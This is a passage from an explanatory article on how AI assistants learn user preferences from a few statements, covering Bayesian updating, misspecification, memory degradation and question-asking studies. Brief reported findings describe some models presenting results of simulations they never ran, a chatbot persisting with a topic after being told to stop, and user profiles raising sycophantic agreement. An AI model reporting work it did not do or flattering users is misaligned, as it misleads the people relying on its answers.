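| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the exact program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Exact program | 58% | 81% |

Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, was no more accurate after four more rounds. Its recommendations may still have changed, but without more of them being right. Qiu and colleagues also tried 30 rounds, step-by-step reasoning and describing the flights as plain numbers, but none of these made a meaningful difference. Llama 3 70B was the main exception, with a gain of 13 points.

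Training Gemma on records of the exact program recommending flights, including its wrong guesses in early rounds, helped much more. This worked better than training on records of an assistant that always recommended the right flight, probably because nobody could work out the right answer from the evidence available in the first round. The program's wrong guesses still showed what a sensible assistant would recommend at that point. The training also carried over to hotels, where Gemma's final accuracy rose from 37% to 66%, and to real products in an online shop, where it rose from 54% to 73%.

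In a further test, 500 real people stated their preferences and then chose flights. The untrained models predicted these choices fairly well after one round but didn't improve with more. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to people's predictable tastes. Van Steenkiste and Linzen, who worked on the study, describe the shortcut in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) as "assuming everyone wants the cheapest option". Here too, the learning curve was probably flat because the models already knew what people generally want, not because they learned quickly about each person.

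The models in the study are old. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, looked more closely at how much models change their estimates, though they also used older ones (seven versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5). In one test, each model saw 100 flips of a biased coin and estimated the chance of heads after each flip. If $h$ of the first $t$ flips were heads and every bias was equally likely at the start, the correct estimate is

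$$\frac{1+h}{2+t}$$

After eight heads in ten flips, the Bayesian estimate of the chance of heads, starting from a uniform prior, is 9/12, or 75%. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Moving too far can also make a preference model settle early, because once it is almost certain, a few contrary statements may hardly affect it.

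A second test came closer to inferring preferences. The models saw 50 film ratings from a simulated viewer, one at a time, with the titles hidden. They had to identify which of four types of viewer it was and predict the rating for another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how far the models' probabilities were from the exact ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). The largest Llama model was closer than the smallest on the viewer's type (45 versus 61) but further off on the predicted rating (53 versus 28). Some gap was unavoidable because the exact calculation used more detailed information about each type.

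Newer models can update almost perfectly if they are given the rules. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds in which a model had to work out which of eight classes a protein belonged to. The model received the starting probabilities and a full description of how each class affects the experimental results. When models had to answer immediately, the probability they gave to the right class ended at least 30 percentage points below the exact method's. When they could reason first, their probabilities were almost exact, and the best model matched the exact method's performance.

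A harder version of the calculation required a simulation, and some models' answers included results from simulations they could not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the exact answer once it could run code.

Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the probabilities contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of contradiction. When they asked the questions within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities were contradictory in only 10% of scenarios. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the probabilities between conversations. This could matter for an assistant that learns about a user over many separate chats.

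If a model has stopped updating, more statements or more varied ones won't help. A stronger model, time to reason, or training like Gemma's might help. Even then, an email assistant wouldn't have the exact probabilities that the protein tests supplied. It would have to assume how likely a person who wants short emails is to write "too long", and that assumption may be wrong.

### The true preference isn't among the options

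A model can follow the rules of probability perfectly and still reach the wrong answer if it never considers the right one. This is called misspecification. Suppose that the email assistant considers only two possibilities, that the user wants short emails or that the user wants long ones. It starts with even odds and assumes that each statement fits the right option with a probability of 0.9. The user makes ten statements. Eight ask for shorter emails to colleagues, and two ask for longer emails to clients. The odds in favour of "short" are then

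$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^8 \times \left(\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right)^2 = 9^6 = 531{,}441$$

The assistant is almost certain that the user wants short emails, and it is wrong about clients because it has treated the two remarks about them as slips. More statements in the same proportions would make it more certain. After 100 statements, the odds in favor of short emails would be $9^{60}$ to 1, and $9^{60}$ has 58 digits.

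Suppose the assistant considers a third possibility, "short for colleagues, long for clients". All ten statements fit this rule, so they are 81 times as likely under it as under "short". Even if the assistant had initially considered the rule only a hundredth as likely as "short", the two remarks about clients would make the two options nearly equal, and a third such remark would put the rule ahead by about 7 to 1. But if all ten statements had been about colleagues, both options would have fitted them equally well, so the assistant needs at least one statement about clients as well as a model that includes the rule.

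Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that when a model is wrong, under certain conditions, the posterior probability ends up within a particular set of options as evidence grows. That set depends on the model, on which options had any probability at the start, and on where the observations really come from. It may contain more than one option, and the posterior may never settle on one of them.

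Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, studied a much wider class of models and showed that the posterior concentrates near the available options with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If $p$ gives the true probability of each kind of statement and $q$ gives the probability under one of the options, the divergence is

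$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

In the email example, 80% of statements ask for shorter emails. The option "short" predicts 90%, a divergence of 0.04, and "long" predicts 10%, a divergence of 1.36. Neither option is accurate, but "short" is closer, so the posterior moves towards it. The formula only measures how well an option predicts what the user says, so the posterior would still move towards "short" if half of the user's emails went to clients but only a fifth of their remarks were about client emails.

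A posterior may also fail to settle. Suppose the user in the email example is equally likely to comment on emails to colleagues and emails to clients, so that "short" and "long" are equally far from the truth. After 100 statements, requests for one length could easily outnumber requests for the other by ten by chance. The odds in favor of that length would then be $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion to one. Later statements could reverse the balance, and the assistant would become just as certain of the opposite.

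Qiu and colleagues' exact program was probably misspecified for real people. It treats every choice as the flight that best fits the user's preferences, so a single careless choice permanently rules out the true preferences. A user who chose carelessly one time in ten would have a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five rounds. Participants' choices often conflicted with the preferences they had stated. The exact program did better than the trained language models with simulated users but worse with real people.

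More statements can at least expose a bad model if someone checks how well it fits them. In the email assistant's model, each statement has a one-in-ten chance of being a slip. If that were right, two or more slips in ten statements would happen about 26% of the time, so the first ten give little reason to doubt the model. Twenty or more slips in 100 would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The odds between "short" and "long" can't reveal this problem, because they only compare the two options with each other.

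The format of the notes can also rule out the right answer. A settings form with one field for "preferred length" has no room for "short for colleagues, long for clients", and an assistant told to describe the user in three words is unlikely to write such a rule.

### Several summaries fit the same evidence

Even when a model includes the right answer, the evidence may not favour it. The first seven statements in the running example fit "wants short emails", "wants short emails to colleagues" and "wants short emails to people who know the background". If all three descriptions predict those statements equally well, the statements don't change their relative probabilities. A summariser that has to write a single description will still pick one of the three, and the reader won't see the other two.

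*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026) reports a similar finding for people's choices between two AI responses. In the method it studies, a language model reads the choices and writes principles that might explain them, such as favouring the response that shows understanding of the user's concern. The program selects 30 principles, and a language model uses them to predict unseen choices.

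On a test set of 400 choices, a list of principles written by DeepSeek v3.1 led to the right answer 65.7% of the time, and one written by GPT-4o-mini did so 66.0% of the time. Yet the two lists had little in common. Many of DeepSeek's principles were about relationships and understanding, while many of GPT-4o-mini's were about practical advice and inviting the user to say more. The two lists would give readers very different impressions of what people had wanted.

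This comparison is limited because Clifford and colleagues chose the two lists for their close scores. The choices that the lists were meant to explain came from many people, and both lists were wrong about a third of the time, so neither may explain them well. The researchers also point out that a language model can fill gaps in a list with its own ideas about what makes a good response. Two quite different lists could therefore score equally well partly because the models that applied them had similar ideas. Even more summaries would probably fit just seven statements from one user.

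A summary's predictions also depend on which model applies it and how. Clifford and colleagues applied the same lists of principles in two ways, by giving the whole list to a language model and by counting how many principles favoured each response. The two methods agreed on only 73% of choices. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time, compared with 81% for the same model run twice.

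The researchers then rewrote weak principles using examples where those principles had failed. Some of the new principles included exceptions, such as for requests that call for brevity. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%, but accuracy with the language model rose by only one point.

The summary "brief and informal" has the same problem. It doesn't specify whether to include a friendly opening that would make an email longer, so a new model could write different emails from the same summary.

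When several summaries of a user's preferences all predict the user's statements, a statement about a case where the summaries disagree can help separate them, while more statements of the same kind can't. If the user says that a draft to a colleague who missed the meeting is too short, "wants short emails to colleagues" becomes less likely, and "wants short emails to people who know the background" becomes more likely. A different model may produce a different summary from the same statements, but that summary is no better supported unless the model has more information about people in general.

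However varied a user's statements are, they can't show whether the user tends to ask for what they want or for the opposite. The calculation with ten statements assumed that 90% of them reflect what the user really wants. If only 60% did, the odds in favour of "short" would fall from 531,441 to about 11. If only 10% did, so that the user usually asked for the opposite of what they wanted, the odds would be 531,441 to 1 in favour of "long". A user who wants short emails and usually says so would make the same remarks, with the same probabilities, as a user who wants long emails and usually asks for short ones, so no number of remarks could distinguish them.

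In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out that what people do depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, so the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. They argue that choosing the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem, because an absurd one can be about as simple as a sensible one. An observer therefore has to assume something about how preferences lead to behaviour.

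The designer of an email assistant can safely assume that most users aren't perverse, but less extreme versions of the problem are harder to dismiss. When a tired user picks the shorter draft, for example, the assistant's conclusion depends on the rate of careless choices it assumes for tired people.

### The evidence is one-sided, outdated or about someone else

An assistant can also reason well and still reach the wrong answer because its evidence is bad. Some evidence is one-sided and leaves gaps, such as when every remark is about colleagues. Other evidence is wrong about the user because it describes someone else or because the user has changed.

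In a blog post about personalisation, Google described a hypothetical user with hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course. Its system inferred that he loved golf, but he was only there for his son. The example appears in Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*.

Hundreds of photographs may be weak evidence if they all have the same explanation. Suppose a system treats each photograph as only 5% more likely to come from a golfer than from a golfer's parent. If it counts 300 photographs as independent evidence, the odds in favour of "golfer" rise by a factor of $1.05^{300}$, or more than two million. If it instead attributes them all to the user's regular visits to the course, the odds barely change. Under the first method, more photographs from the same course would increase the system's confidence without improving its accuracy.

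Text can cause the same confusion between people. A user who asks about a child's attention disorder may later get productivity advice meant for someone who has the disorder. If two people share an account, one person's job search can affect the answers the other gets. The email user might say "she likes these really short" while drafting a message for a manager. An assistant that stored only "likes really short emails" would then attribute the manager's preference to the user.

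Hindustan Times also reports that Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, had told a chatbot that he had a wife and three children. After he and his wife separated, this information was out of date, and he had to correct it so that the chatbot wouldn't include her in a trip he was planning. The chatbot then kept bringing up the divorce, including when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about a bad day at work.

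The divorce was a true and current fact, but the chatbot applied it to conversations where it wasn't wanted, so the second problem was mainly one of scope. Del Rosario says he told it to stop commenting on the divorce at every chance, but it "wouldn't let go of it". After another user mentioned being a British expat, a chatbot recommended a bar for a "proper pint", although he had moved to the United States for American bars. The chatbot had inferred a false preference from a true stored fact. These anecdotes don't show how common such mistakes are.

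A preference can go out of date without any signal to the assistant. In another hypothetical example from Hindustan Times, someone tells a chatbot they are training for a marathon and later tears a knee ligament. Because they don't mention the injury, the chatbot's memory stays the same and it keeps suggesting meals for a very active person.

Old evidence can slow the correction even when the user does speak up. Suppose the email user has asked for shorter emails 20 times, then moves to a job where colleagues expect long ones. If every statement counts equally, it takes 20 requests for longer emails to bring the odds back to even. If each new statement reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, six requests are enough.

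An assistant that forgets faster also forgets rare preferences that are still true, because a fixed rate of forgetting applies equally to preferences that have expired and ones that seldom come up. After 20 later statements, a single remark about clients would have only 12% of its original weight.

More evidence from the same misleading source makes the error worse, while a direct correction can fix it at once, as it would for the hypothetical golfer's father. But the user has to notice the mistake first, and the reply may not show which memory caused it. A better model could allow for the possibility that the photographs show someone else's hobby, or that the user has stopped training, but only if its notes record where and when each piece of evidence arose. If the memory contains only "loves golf", no model can infer that the golfer was the user's son.

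### Repeated rewriting loses detail

An assistant may receive the right evidence and understand it, then lose it while revising its own notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied this in AI agents that turn experience into written lessons. Most of the tests involved puzzles, simulated chores or online tasks, so they provide no direct evidence about users' preferences, but the agents revise their notes much as an assistant might revise a summary of a user's preferences.

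In the clearest test, the researchers chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any notes. They gave it the correct solutions and had it go through the puzzles repeatedly, updating a set of lessons after each one. By the tenth round, it could solve only ten of the 19 using its lessons. When it instead wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

Testing a model on puzzles it has just solved can exaggerate a later decline, because some of those successes may have been lucky. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after the first pass and 38.5% after the tenth. Lucky successes at the start can't explain the fall between the first and tenth passes.

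Another experiment varied what the model could do when it updated its notes.

| Method of updating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes only, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add notes only, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no notes | 76.6% |

Mistakes in the model's old notes seem to have done more harm by influencing new notes than rewriting did, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step. Letting the model add notes but not rewrite them gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes from it as well gained another 20. Even the best version with notes did worse than the original records, which suggests that some useful information is lost the first time a model summarises it.

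The study describes several ways notes go wrong. Models sometimes combined lessons from different types of problem. They also left out when a lesson applied, so lessons from one household chore interfered with a similar one. If the puzzles were all of one kind, the notes came to fit those puzzles, and the model failed on simple variations.

For the email user, one rewrite might shorten the summary "brief with colleagues who were in the meeting, long and formal with clients" to "brief, long and formal with clients", and another might shorten that to "brief". Every later rewrite could easily keep "brief" because it has no details left to remove.

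Small losses add up when the assistant rewrites the summary every day from the previous version. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving a given detail, that detail has a 74% chance of surviving a month and less than a 3% chance of surviving a year.

More capable models don't clearly avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four newer models full control over their notes for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without notes, peaked at 80% with them, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. GLM 5.2 lost its whole gain, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended lower than it started.

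More statements can make the loss worse if each one triggers another rewrite. A new remark about clients would restore the missing rule until a later rewrite removed it again. Varying the statements may not help either, since notes deteriorated faster when the agents had to combine different kinds of task in one update.

A more promising procedure is to keep the user's original remarks and write each new summary from them instead of from the previous summary. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping original records and turning them into lessons, the agents kept mostly original records and generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to write lessons at every step. After each round, LILO similarly goes back to everything the person has said. Keeping every record would eventually become impractical for an agent with thousands of long tasks, but it is much easier for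 the email assistant because the user's remarks are only a few words each. The assistant can store each remark with the email's date and recipient.

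## What can an assistant do when it has only a few statements?

An assistant with only a few statements can ask the user questions, show the user what it has inferred, or limit where it applies its inferences. In the email example, one question about clients could reveal more than another seven remarks about colleagues. Experiments with real people support asking and showing, although many of the gains were modest. The participants also answered questions or made choices in a set task rather than commenting on their own work. The case for limits comes mainly from tests of what goes wrong when a model receives a user profile it doesn't need.

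### Choosing questions by what they would reveal

Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the email user wants short emails to clients, whether they want informal ones, and whether colleagues who missed a meeting should get the background. Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight possible preference models. If all eight are equally likely, asking "Should emails to clients be short?" leaves four, whatever the answer. A second question of this kind leaves two, and a third identifies the right one.

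The *expected information gain* of a question is the average amount by which its answer reduces uncertainty about the user's preferences. Rainforth (2026), in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, defines it as

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y;x)}\big[H[p(\theta \mid y;x)]\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the preference model, $x$ the question, $y$ the answer and $H$ the uncertainty. Eight equally likely models have an uncertainty of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits and four have 2 bits, so the question about short emails to clients gains 1 bit. A very specific question gains less. If only one of the eight models would answer yes, the answer will usually be no and leave seven models, so the expected gain is $3 - \frac{7}{8}\log_2 7$, or about 0.54 bits. "Do you like short emails to colleagues?" gains nothing, because all eight models predict the same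 answer.

The same quantity can take another form:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[p(y;x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta;x)]\big]$$

The first term is how hard the answer is to predict now, and the second is how hard it would be to predict for someone who knew the user's preferences. The two terms cancel for a question such as "Is the meeting on Tuesday or Thursday?", whose answer doesn't depend on those preferences. Careless answers also lower the gain. If the user answers wrongly one time in ten, the question about short emails to clients yields only about 0.53 bits.

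An assistant can't list every possible preference model, so BED-LLM, the method Rainforth describes, has a language model propose some. In a test on film preferences, each proposal is a short profile, such as a viewer who loves fast-paced thrillers and isn't fond of subtitles. BED-LLM discards the profiles that conflict with the user's earlier answers, generates several questions, estimates how much information each would provide and asks the most informative one.

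The proposals need some variety, which language models don't readily produce. In a guessing game, a model learned that a mystery person had contributed to the arts and not to science. Its 200 guesses after that included only six names, and 93 of the guesses were Vincent van Gogh. An email assistant with the same tendency might consider only a few stereotypical users and never ask about the preferences that distinguish its actual user from them.

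Language models also seem to be poor judges of which question to ask. When GPT-4o had 20 questions to identify a celebrity, it succeeded in 86% of games with BED-LLM and 45% when it asked its own questions. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer gave 64%. When GPT-4o had BED-LLM's candidate questions but picked the most informative one by its own judgement, it succeeded in 50%. Without the step that discards conflicting guesses, the success rate was 52%.

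BED-LLM also led to better film recommendations for 200 simulated users, who answered up to five questions each. Neither test involved real users, and the models are now old. A celebrity is also a much more definite target than a person's taste in films, and taste in emails is even less definite.

### What happens when real people answer

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested GATE, a method in which the language model chooses what to ask. GPT-4 spent five minutes asking participants about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it would be ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text looked like valid email addresses. It asked one group open questions, asked another yes-or-no questions, and gave a third invented examples to judge. For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes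 writing a description of their preferences, and two groups labelled real news articles. GPT-4 then predicted how each of the 388 participants would judge a set of test cases.

Open questions did better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for the ethics of stealing bread. They also did better than labelling real articles. The main measure averaged the improvement over the whole five minutes, so it reflected speed as well as accuracy. The advantage at the end of the five minutes was not always statistically significant. Li and colleagues conclude that GATE learns faster than the alternatives and then stops improving, at which point further questions may not be worth the user's time. Learning quickly is still useful when an assistant has only a few statements.

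Asking more questions doesn't always reveal a wider range of preferences, because an assistant can get stuck on one subject. In one transcript, a participant mentions loving post-apocalyptic fiction, and more than ten turns later the assistant is still asking about it. When the participant asks to talk about running instead, the assistant asks whether running could build resilience in a post-apocalyptic scenario. An email assistant could make the same mistake by following each remark about colleagues with another question about them.

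*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserAlign, a program that asks the user only to choose between finished responses. The program generates a pool of responses to the user's request and represents each as a list of numbers. It treats the user's preferences as weights on those numbers. In each round, it pairs the response that scores highest under its current estimate of the weights with the response that could beat it by the widest margin under any weights that are still possible. The user's choice rules out all weights that would have predicted the opposite choice. When the widest possible margin is small enough, the program stops and returns its best response. LILO similarly favours settings whose value is still uncertain, but it learns from free text.

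In the human evaluation, 960 participants chose between answers to questions about food or between generated images. Half played a character from a short description and half followed their own tastes. Each then compared the chosen response with the one the model would have given by default. The table shows how often people following their own tastes preferred the chosen response.

| Method | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 comparisons | Images, 10 comparisons | Images, 20 comparisons |
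|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Randomly chosen pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| Random response, no questions | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |

Most of the benefit came from asking for any comparisons, even random ones. Five random comparisons about food raised the figure by almost 30 points, and choosing them carefully added six more. With 120 people in each group, all four of UserAlign's advantages over random pairs could be due to chance, though this is less likely for the nine-point gap after ten food comparisons. The advantage was clearer among people playing a character (89.2% against 78.3% for random pairs after ten food comparisons), perhaps because a short description produces more consistent choices than a person's own taste.

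UserAlign gains speed by assuming that users never choose wrongly, so one mistaken choice can rule out their true preferences. The same could happen with Qiu and colleagues' exact program. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people's preferences are usually clear and stable during a short task.

The program also starts over with each request. Making ten comparisons might be reasonable when choosing a picture to hang on a wall, but few people would make ten to get one three-line email. To justify the effort, the assistant would have to apply what it learned to later emails, which Pădurean and colleagues leave to future work.

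### What questions cost the user

People often object that questions are tiresome. When Li and colleagues had participants rate mental demand from 1 to 7, answering the model's questions was generally no more demanding than writing a description, and judging examples or answering yes or no was especially easy. But these participants were paid to explain their preferences. The email user wants to send an email, so a fairer comparison would be with getting a draft immediately. UserAlign's sessions averaged about 7.5 minutes, including the final comparisons, which is longer than many emails take to write.

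Questions may also lead people toward particular answers. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing people who had answered the model's questions with people who had only written a description. For most test cases, about the same share of each group said yes, so they found no sign that the model had moved people in a particular direction. This check would miss changes that cancel out, such as one person becoming stricter about stealing bread while another became more lenient.

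Participants said that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This helps if a user has a preference but forgot to mention it. For someone without a settled preference, like some of the people behind the CoShop shopping test, it may be impossible to tell whether the questions uncovered a preference or created one.

The wording of a question probably affects the answer too. "Should emails to clients be short as well?" encourages the user to say yes, while "How should emails to clients be different?" presupposes a difference. Showing the user a short and a long draft for the same client avoids both problems, but comparing drafts takes longer than answering a question.

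### Showing the user what the assistant inferred

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reduces the ambiguity of people's choices by telling users what the model has inferred after each choice and letting them correct it.

The program first needs a list of qualities that people might care about. A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one. It then condenses the reasons into named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" and "action intensity" for films. For each dimension, the model judges which of two options scores higher, and the program learns from many such judgements how to place any option on that dimension.

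Participants in the experiments made 20 choices, and the program used ten dimensions. After each choice, it displayed statements about the three dimensions on which the two options differed most, such as "You aren't into action intensity". One group could keep or remove each statement. Another could move it along a five-level scale, from "prefer to skip" to "love". In the first version, the program turns the responses into a prior, or starting estimate, for the weight on dimension $k$:

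$$\bar{\theta}_k = \frac{\sum_t a_{t,k}\,v_{t,k}}{n_k}$$

$n_k$ is the number of times the program displayed a statement about that dimension, and $v_{t,k}$ is the direction and strength of the statement. $a_{t,k}$ is 1 if the participant kept the statement and 0 if they removed it. In the version with a scale, the level the participant selected replaces $a_{t,k}\,v_{t,k}$. The program then finds the weights that best fit both the choices and the prior:

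$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t^{\top}\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar{\theta}\|^2$$

Here $u_t$ lists the differences between the two options, and $y_t$ is 1 if the participant chose the first option and 0 if they chose the second. The first term favours weights that explain the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards the prior. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the last two terms.

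Suppose the email user picks a draft that is one unit shorter and one unit less formal than the other. With $\lambda = 1$ and no feedback, brevity and informality each get a weight of 0.34, because the choice fits both explanations equally well. If the user then keeps "You like brevity" and removes "You like informality", the priors are 1 and 0. With $\mu = 1$, the weights become 0.65 and 0.15, so the correction separates the two explanations, which the choice alone could not do. (The real program also rescales the prior, which this example ignores.)

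Removing a statement only sets its prior to zero, so a user who actually prefers formal emails would look indifferent. The five-level scale lets that user choose the opposite of the statement.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy on choices the model had not been given.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
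|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, compared with ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing statements, compared with named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Moving statements along the scale, compared with named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gains came from limiting the model to ten meaningful dimensions, before participants had corrected anything. Corrections then helped in three of the four cases. They helped most after only a few choices, and as choices accumulated, the models with and without corrections became more similar. An assistant therefore has the most to gain from showing its inferences when it has few statements.

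The researchers chose the constants for these accuracy figures after the experiment, using cross-validation: they tested each setting on people whose data they hadn't used to select it. For moral dilemmas, the original program had given the prior too much weight. A company using the method for emails would probably need a pilot study to find suitable settings.

In all four comparisons, participants preferred the profile that included their corrections. For films, they did so even when they had only kept or removed statements, which hadn't improved accuracy. The comparison between preference and accuracy isn't exact, because participants saw profiles from the original settings. Still, the result is another reason not to judge a summary by approval alone, especially since people may like a profile simply because they helped write it.

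The method has no clear way of handling scope. "You like brevity" doesn't specify whether the preference applies to colleagues or clients, and the program only displays dimensions on which the two options differ. If every choice is between drafts to colleagues, the program will never display anything about clients. Wojtowicz and colleagues produced 15 dimensions for the responses of language models, including conciseness and formality, but didn't test them with people. These dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation between responses, compared with roughly 15% for films and moral dilemmas.

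### Correcting an inference and restricting its use

Users may want to control an inference even when it is right. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) used a tool to show 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories, with a confidence score for each inference and links to the messages behind it. Participants rated 215 inferences about their identity, habits, relationships, goals and interests. They chose about half of these, and the tool added others that it classified as sensitive, so the ratings don't describe a typical set of inferences.

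Participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences were wrong in ways that an email assistant could easily repeat. One participant had pasted a job advertisement, and an inference presented details from it as facts about that person. Another inference described a single request as a habit, and the participant wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time."

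Other inferences were accurate but unwelcome. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate, but considered 23 of those not worth the system knowing. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't want it to remember anything about family or emotions. Deleting the inference would solve this problem, but some participants preferred to keep an accurate inference and restrict who could use it. They were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's provider using its inferences (3.75 out of 5), and much less so with advertisers (2.58) or outside apps that act on a user's behalf (2.34).

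Users therefore need one way to mark an inference as false and another to mark it as true but not to be used. A user who likes informal emails might still not want that preference to affect a letter to a client. Settings pages already let users correct a summary, but users have to remember to visit them. A short note beside the draft would reach users when the preference matters, but it would also give them more to read.

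### Limiting where a preference applies

An assistant that keeps each remark with its context can also record how confident it is in the inference and where the inference applies. In place of "brief and informal", its notes on one of the user's remarks might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User's words | "Cut the background, she was in the meeting" |
| Context | Email to a colleague about a meeting she attended |
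| Inference | Leave out background that the reader already knows |
| Confidence | High for colleagues, unknown for clients |
| Use | Drafting emails only |

The context shows that the remark contains no direct evidence about clients. The confidence entry is useful only if it changes what the assistant does, for example by making it ask before applying the preference to a client. The entry also needs checking against what users say, because a "high" label is misleading if users reject half of the inferences marked that way.

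Restricting use matters because a model given a profile tends to use it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with and without a profile of the user's age, profession, health, emotions, preferences and other attributes. Some questions had nothing to do with the user. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 meant no unnecessary references to the profile. With a profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 100 to 26.5, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell only to 97.3. A profile also lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 percentage points across three models and three standard tests of reasoning and knowledge.

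Profiles also narrowed the models' advice. For each request, the researchers collected about 20 possible suggestions and identified the ones that would be useful to a particular user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful suggestions without a profile and 34.2% with one. Personalisation is meant to narrow advice somewhat, but the omitted suggestions included ones that suited the person in the profile. This would be like an assistant never offering the email user the option of a longer draft.

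Asking the model to consider first whether it needed the user's information solved only part of the problem. In a test that combined profiles with memories from past conversations, this step raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding unnecessary references from 15.6 to 91.0. But the share of useful suggestions rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83.0% when the model had no information about the user. Leaving an irrelevant preference out of the request is probably safer than relying on the model to ignore it.

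When Wang and colleagues supplied only retrieved memories, and only if a program judged that the question needed them, all seven commercial models scored at least 98.6 for avoiding unnecessary references. The models still omitted useful suggestions more often than they did without any memories, so selective retrieval doesn't remove that risk. These scores rely heavily on language models' judgements, though human reviewers agreed with them about 84% to 90% of the time.

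A profile can also make a model too agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models endorsed a user's statement when they should have corrected or questioned it. The study tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. A profile of a different user had little effect, so the added text itself wasn't the cause.

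The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The messages were designed to invite agreement, and the profiles described whole people, so a note about email length would probably have a smaller effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving a profile out when a task calls for factual correction. The email user's taste for brevity doesn't affect whether a figure in the email is correct, so the assistant could check the figure without access to the summary.

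### When to guess and when to ask

Li and colleagues describe the general problem as minimising a weighted sum of two costs:

$$\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f,\hat{f})$$

$C(s)$ is the user's effort in supplying the information $s$, and $A(f,\hat{f})$ is the mismatch between what the user wants and what the model predicts. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each. The experiments fixed the time at five minutes, so they didn't test how an assistant should balance effort against mismatch.

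Suppose answering a question about an email takes the user ten seconds and rewriting a bad draft takes two minutes. If the assistant guesses instead of asking, and is right with probability $p$, the user loses $120(1-p)$ seconds on average, which is less than ten only if $p$ is above about 92%. If the assistant would apply the same guess to ten emails before the user corrected it, $p$ would have to be above 99%. A question about a lasting preference is therefore worth more than a question about one draft. A wrong guess in an email that the assistant sends without review could do far more harm than the loss of two minutes.

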